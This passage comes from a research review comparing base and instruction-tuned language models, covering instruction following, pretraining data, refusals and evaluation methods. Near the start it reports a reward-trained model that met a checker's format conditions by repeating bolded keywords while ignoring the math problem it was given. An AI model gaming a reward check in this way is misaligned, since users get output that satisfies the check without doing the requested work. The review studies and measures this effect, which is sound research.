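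The main test was IFEval, which has 25 types of checkable condition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2 after reward training from the base model. A version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training rose from 81.1 to 92.2 with the same kind of reward training. On IFBench, a new test with 58 unfamiliar types of condition, the model trained from base scored higher, with 54.1 against 44.6. That model also used a chat template that encouraged it to reason first and had room for much longer outputs, so its lead may not come from skipping the earlier tuning.

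A model can meet the conditions in a request without carrying out the request. A Qwen 2.5 base model trained this way scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on school math problems. In one example from the paper, the prompt gave a math problem about a flower shop and set conditions on length, highlighting and keywords. The model repeatedly wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold and did not address the problem.

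Pyatkin and colleagues reduced this by adding a second reward, from a model that judges whether a response answers the prompt. In a model that had already been tuned, this restored most of its AlpacaEval score, raising it from 21.3 to 31.6, but lowered its IFEval score from 92.2 to 86.1 and its IFBench score from 44.6 to 30. Base models can evidently learn to satisfy a checker quickly, but the behavior they learn depends on what it checks.

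### Worse at predicting documents

Training a model to carry out commands by default should make it worse at predicting web pages, where commands often go unanswered. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in versions of Llama 2 and OLMo trained with human preferences. On all nine collections of text it tested, including Wikipedia and recent news, these models gave the actual next tokens lower probabilities than their base models did.

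More surprisingly, this was also true of conversations with chat assistants, which are much closer to what the tuned models write. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on the same collections, and the tuned ones still did worse, so the loss is hard to reverse, at least with ordinary training on documents.

The tuned models also ranked tokens less accurately, so they had not merely become overconfident. Li and colleagues measured this on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, by counting how many wrong tokens a model ranked above the right one. The average was 7.6 for the base Llama 2 7B and 10.0 for its tuned version. At 70 billion parameters, it was 6.2 for the base model and 8.6 for the tuned one.

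The tuned models were, however, very good at predicting their own outputs. They gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed below 0.7. Much of this predictability comes from repetition across responses. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the same prompt, about a quarter of them on average shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. They call the shared passages anchor spans and think they serve as an outline that keeps a long response on track.

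Li and colleagues argue that some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because a model that acts toward a goal has to make its own next steps predictable, while a model of documents has to keep all the uncertainty of real text. That is plausible, but results from two families of models aren't enough to establish it. OpenAI had also recovered most of InstructGPT's losses on standard tests by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest using the tuned model to choose what to do and the base model to predict what would happen next.

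## Base models trained on instruction data, 2024 to 2026

Many developers now include instructions and responses in pretraining data, so a model released as a base model may have been trained on many examples of an assistant carrying out a command. It still counts as a base model in this report because it has only been trained to predict text. But more of that text now shows a command followed by an answer, and a model that predicts such text well will carry out some bare commands that GPT-3 would have continued.

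### Where the instructions come from

Web crawls now contain text written by chat assistants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted their conversations with it and websites published articles it had written, which crawlers collect whether or not developers want them. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama had trained on other models' outputs. They therefore included davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, and compared it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the air. Estimates of how much AI-written text a particular model trained on are mostly guesswork, because few developers publish their data and web pages rarely disclose that an AI wrote them.

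Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, using a language model to rephrase web pages or write questions and answers about them. The Nemotron-CC dataset includes both kinds of text. The questions and answers can teach a model that an answer follows a question, even if no assistant appears in the text.

Instruction data can also enter during mid-training, a late part of pretraining. Developers lower the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters. They call this annealing and often switch to a smaller amount of better data at the same time. If that data includes instructions and responses, the model trains on them near the end, which may give them more influence than their share of the tokens suggests.

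All three kinds of text make an answer more likely after a command, so a model's outputs alone can't establish which kind was responsible.

### What developers disclose

The Qwen developers wrote in their report on Qwen2 that they had put instruction data into pretraining to improve instruction following, as they had with earlier Qwen models, and that Qwen models had helped write pretraining text. Xu describes Qwen2.5's pretraining as a curriculum of 18 trillion tokens that ends with an anneal on data as good as that used for supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math, a version for mathematics, included question-answer pairs from chat models' data. They guess from the model's behavior that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, with no labels in between.

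The evidence on Llama 3.1 is weaker. Xu lists the model's pretraining as pure next-token prediction, but attributes the base model's partial ability to follow instructions to a curriculum somewhere between those of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The only evidence for that curriculum is the behavior it is supposed to explain. The label "next-token prediction" doesn't show whether the pretraining data included instructions, because a developer can use the same objective on a chat transcript as on a novel.

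OLMo is the easiest of these models to check because its developers publish their training data. They did not deliberately add instruction data to the first version's pretraining, but its web text would still have included some FAQ pages and answer keys.

### Base models that refuse

The research post *Base LLMs refuse too* shows how hard it is to trace a behavior to its source. It reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already had. A steering direction taken from the chat model could cause or prevent refusals in the base model.

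Critics questioned whether these were pure base models. Qwen's developers had a record of putting instruction data into pretraining, and Gemma 2's developers had filtered their pretraining data to make harmful content less likely. The post's results give this objection some support. In LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release, the researchers did not find the same pattern of chat training reinforcing an existing mechanism.

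The prompts' wording could also explain the refusals, without any leaked chat data. The prompts had labels for a user and an assistant, and a character called an assistant might well refuse to help with a crime. A further test used Pythia 12B, a base model whose training corpus, the Pile, predates ChatGPT. With only the two labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. After an introduction describing a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant, it refused all of them, although many refusals were clumsy.

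The Pythia result shows that a base model can refuse without having seen ChatGPT's refusals. Chat data may still have affected the newer models, which refused much more often with simple labels. But Pythia is a weaker model that often wrote nonsense, so the difference between 13% and 48% could come from ability as well as data. Settling this would take two models trained the same way, except that only one was trained on AI-written text.

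### Two checkpoints from the same run

A release in January 2026 came close to offering such a pair. Arcee AI's announcement, *Trinity Large*, describes a model with 400 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for any one token. Its pretraining had three phases, of 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. The company released Trinity-Large-Base, trained on all 17 trillion tokens, and Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of the first phase.

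Arcee AI says that most base models have "some instruction data baked in" and that its TrueBase model has none. TrueBase was also saved before any annealing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who interviewed the company's staff for his newsletter Interconnects, calls such models "true base models".

It is less clear whether the later model was trained on instruction data. The announcement contrasts TrueBase with ordinary base models, which suggests that the later phases added some. But Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the model card for the 17-trillion-token version, also lists its instruction data as "None". That may mean only that no separate instruction tuning followed pretraining. If it also means that pretraining included no instruction data, the two models don't differ in this respect.

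TrueBase also contains AI-written text. The company's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full dataset, mainly by rephrasing. The last two phases together contain only 7 trillion tokens, so if the run used all the synthetic text, at least 1 trillion tokens of it went into TrueBase. Some of that text could contain questions and answers, even if nobody classed it as instruction data.

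The table compares the scores on that card with those in Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the card for the earlier checkpoint.

| Test | Examples in prompt | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 5 | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 8 | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 4 | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| HellaSwag (passage endings) | 5 | 88.1% | 90.1% |
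| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0 | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The later model gained 17 points on competition math but only 2 on HellaSwag. Many worked solutions in the later phases could explain this difference, but so could the 7 trillion additional tokens or the anneal. The scores are even weaker evidence about how the model handles bare commands, because five of the six tests put worked examples in the prompt, and the sixth, ARC-Challenge, has no examples but only compares the probabilities of listed answers.

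The model cards contain no sample outputs, but a researcher could easily test the two models directly by giving each the moon-landing command with no labels, sampling a hundred continuations from each, and counting the explanations and the further commands. If Base explained the moon landing far more often, the extra training would be responsible. The researcher would need a third model, annealed on the same data without any questions and answers, to find out which part of that training mattered.

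### Pretraining on instructions alone

*FineInstructions* replaces pretraining documents entirely with instruction data made from them. The researchers collected about 21.5 million queries from sources such as chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing details with blanks. For each web document, software found six templates for queries the document could answer. A small language model then filled in the blanks and assembled a response, at least 80% of which had to be text copied from the document. Another model graded the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or 5.

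The procedure produced more than a billion pairs, and each puts "Instruction:" before the request and "Answer:" before the response.

To test the data, the researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. Each comparison used the same source documents and number of tokens, so the model trained on the instruction version could not score higher simply because that version was longer. The models made four passes through one collection of about 23 billion tokens and one pass through another of about 300 billion. The table gives results for the larger collection. MixEval consists of questions from standard tests, MT-Bench-101 has a maximum score of 10, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's response to the response from the model in that row.

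| Pretraining data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC mixture | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

On the smaller collection, the MixEval score rose from 17.8% with the original documents to 31.7%. (The paper's text calls this a 69% improvement, but these figures give 78%.)

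Some of the gain probably comes from format. The test prompts used the same two labels as the FineInstructions training data, while the model trained on documents had seen such labels only where web pages used them. The researchers reply that the other synthetic datasets also turn documents into questions and responses, and that nearly all the models' outputs were good enough to judge. The result for the model trained on synthetic questions and answers supports them, because it had also learned to answer but scored 6 points lower on MixEval than the FineInstructions model. It also lost to the FineInstructions model more often than the model trained on plain documents did, so practice at answering a narrow range of questions may hurt performance on open-ended requests.

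The baselines don't include a model trained on documents and then briefly instruction-tuned. That would be the most useful comparison, since LIMA needed only 1,000 examples to make a much larger model respond like an assistant. Without it, it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain after the tuning developers normally do.

Pretraining on pairs alone also has drawbacks. The researchers concede that a model with standard pretraining probably predicts ordinary documents better. Their model gives short answers a low probability because it has learned to write long ones, so it is unsuited to multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options. No one has tested whether it would carry out a command without the labels, but little in its training would have taught it that a list of commands can continue.

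### Answering or continuing

Liu and colleagues measured how often recent base models answer problems. They gave six models 500 problems from MATH, some of them bare commands such as "Find the least positive integer n such that" followed by an equation. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer the problem or continued the text, regardless of whether the answer was right.

Each problem appeared in three prompts. The first contained only the problem. The second used the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. This template introduces a conversation between a User and an Assistant who reasons before answering. The third used Qwen-Math's chat template, with an instruction to reason step by step.

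When the prompt contained only the problem, the Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Both DeepSeek models and Llama 3.1 8B answered more often with the conversation template, as GPT-3's users would have expected of a base model.

Math problems on the web often come with solutions, so base models can be expected to answer some of them. But all of these models presumably saw many of the same web pages, so Qwen2.5's 100% answer rate is hard to explain without the instruction data that its developers disclosed. A low answer rate is weaker evidence that a model saw no instruction data. Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3-Base "a nearly pure base model" because it rarely answered, but a model could have seen plenty of instruction data in a chat format and still continue a problem presented without that format.

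The templates had a large effect on accuracy too. The table gives the average over five math tests for two Qwen2.5-Math base models.

| Prompt | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Conversation template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Problem alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

In GPT-3's time, worked examples and a conversation with an assistant helped, but here the problem alone worked best. A researcher who tried only the conversation template would conclude that the 7-billion-parameter model couldn't do any math. If Liu and colleagues are right about the training data, the best prompt still resembles documents the model has seen, which for Qwen2.5-Math are problems followed immediately by their solutions.

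The choice of prompt can also make later training look more effective than it is. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on suitable problems, it reached about 40% with any of the three prompts. That is 32 points above its score before training with the conversation template, but only 7 points above its score with the problem alone. Much of the 32-point gain would be the recovery of an ability that the template had suppressed.

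With a longer prompt, recent base models can behave much like older ones. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of many kinds of texts. The base models, which included the largest Llama 3.1 and davinci-002, continued the text. The tuned models tended to treat the text as a task, for example by summarizing it, rating it or answering questions in it, and continued it only when explicitly instructed to. Five hundred words establish the document type far better than a single command does, so any instruction data Llama 3.1 had seen made little difference here.

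### Worked examples in 2026

Some researchers still don't rely on base models to follow an instruction given without examples. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked models to choose at random with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The tuned models received only the request, in their usual chat template. The base models first saw three sample questions with answers, because base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions". Jang and colleagues didn't want to mistake a failure to follow the request for an inability to choose at random.

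They measured the error as

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

where $P(x)$ is how often the model chose option $x$ and $Q(x)$ is how often it should have. A model that always chooses A when the target is 70/30 has an error of 0.30. Averaged over five targets, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had errors of 0.19 to 0.20, and their tuned versions had errors of 0.34 to 0.54.

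The base and tuned models had different prompts, so the prompts might have caused the difference. Jang and colleagues checked this by giving every model the three examples and changing only the parameters:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. With identical prompts, the error for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.198 in the base model to 0.459 in the tuned model. When the prompts differed, it rose from 0.203 to 0.540, so about three quarters of the gap remained with identical prompts. For OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, almost all of the gap remained.

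This format is good for comparing base and tuned models, but it can't show how often the base models would have complied without examples. Jang and colleagues used it for every family, including Qwen2.5, which had answered all of Liu and colleagues' math problems. A model that reliably answers math problems may still continue an odd request to pick a letter at random, because its training data contained many more math problems than requests like that.

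### What a score measures

Suppose that a model tries to answer a fraction $a$ of the questions in a test and gets a fraction $c$ of those right. If everything else counts as wrong, its score is

$$s = a \times c$$

In a hypothetical example, one model answers only 40% of the questions but gets 80% of those right, so it scores 32%. Another answers every question and gets 35% right. The second model scores higher, although the first is more than twice as accurate on the questions it answers. A cue such as "Answer:" could raise the first model's score to 80%, provided the questions it skipped were no harder than the rest.

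A low score can therefore mean that the prompt had the wrong format. For this reason, Reynolds and McDonell wanted researchers to report scores with and without non-attempts, which requires the answering rate that Liu and colleagues measured. If a model's pretraining data included thousands of similar questions with answers, a high score doesn't show that training on ordinary web text alone would have produced it.

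Sampling and grading can change the result as much as the prompt does. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without worked examples, the base Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems, about 33 percentage points more than its instruction-tuned version. With eight examples in the prompt, the base model solved 95.4% and the tuned one 91.5%.

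But the base models had an advantage. The software started each of their attempts with a different likely first token and continued by greedy decoding. For the tuned models, it simply sampled repeatedly. If a base model's most likely first token begins another problem, a less likely one may begin a solution. Scoring only the best of 20 attempts also hides most failures to answer. If samples are independent, a model that answers correctly only 15% of the time would solve a problem within 20 attempts 96% of the time. Munjal and colleagues' results are good evidence that base models can solve these problems, but weak evidence that they would serve a user better than tuned models.

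The grading program also affects the scores. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 points with another, because the two handled answer formatting differently.

### Whether to test base models at all

Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers who study reasoning prioritize tuned models. They compare testing a base model to using a program trained to distinguish benign from malignant tumors to identify patients' sex. If the program did worse on older patients, that wouldn't show that a program trained to identify sex would have the same bias. In their view, a base model's reasoning errors are equally poor evidence about the tuned model.

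The best objection to the comparison is that it no longer fits many base models. The tumor program had no training in identifying a patient's sex, but Qwen2.5's developers deliberately included questions with good answers in its pretraining. Chan and colleagues consider this objection and cite research in which adding correct chains of reasoning to pretraining improved a model's reasoning, and the benefit lasted through later training. They answer that developers deliberately leave wrong answers out of tuning data but not out of pretraining data. In a corpus for OLMo 2, they found texts that demonstrate errors on purpose, including a common mistake about supply and demand.

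That answer shows why a base model would sometimes write a wrong answer, but not that this happens often enough to distort a test. The rate must vary considerably between models and prompts. An error in a textbook is usually followed by a correction, so a researcher can often tell which kind of text the model was writing by letting it continue.

Chan and colleagues accept that researchers can control for the problem, for example by steering a base model toward following instructions. They have doubts about worked examples, because a model may copy the examples' format or mix of answers without doing the task. This is a fair warning, but it is a reason to combine several controls rather than avoid base models. Chan and colleagues also accept that base models' test scores are useful to developers, since these scores often predict how well a model will do after tuning.

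A study of how models respond to a bare command cannot test only tuned models, because it needs to measure whether a model attempts the task. In a test of reasoning, variation in whether models attempt the task is a nuisance.
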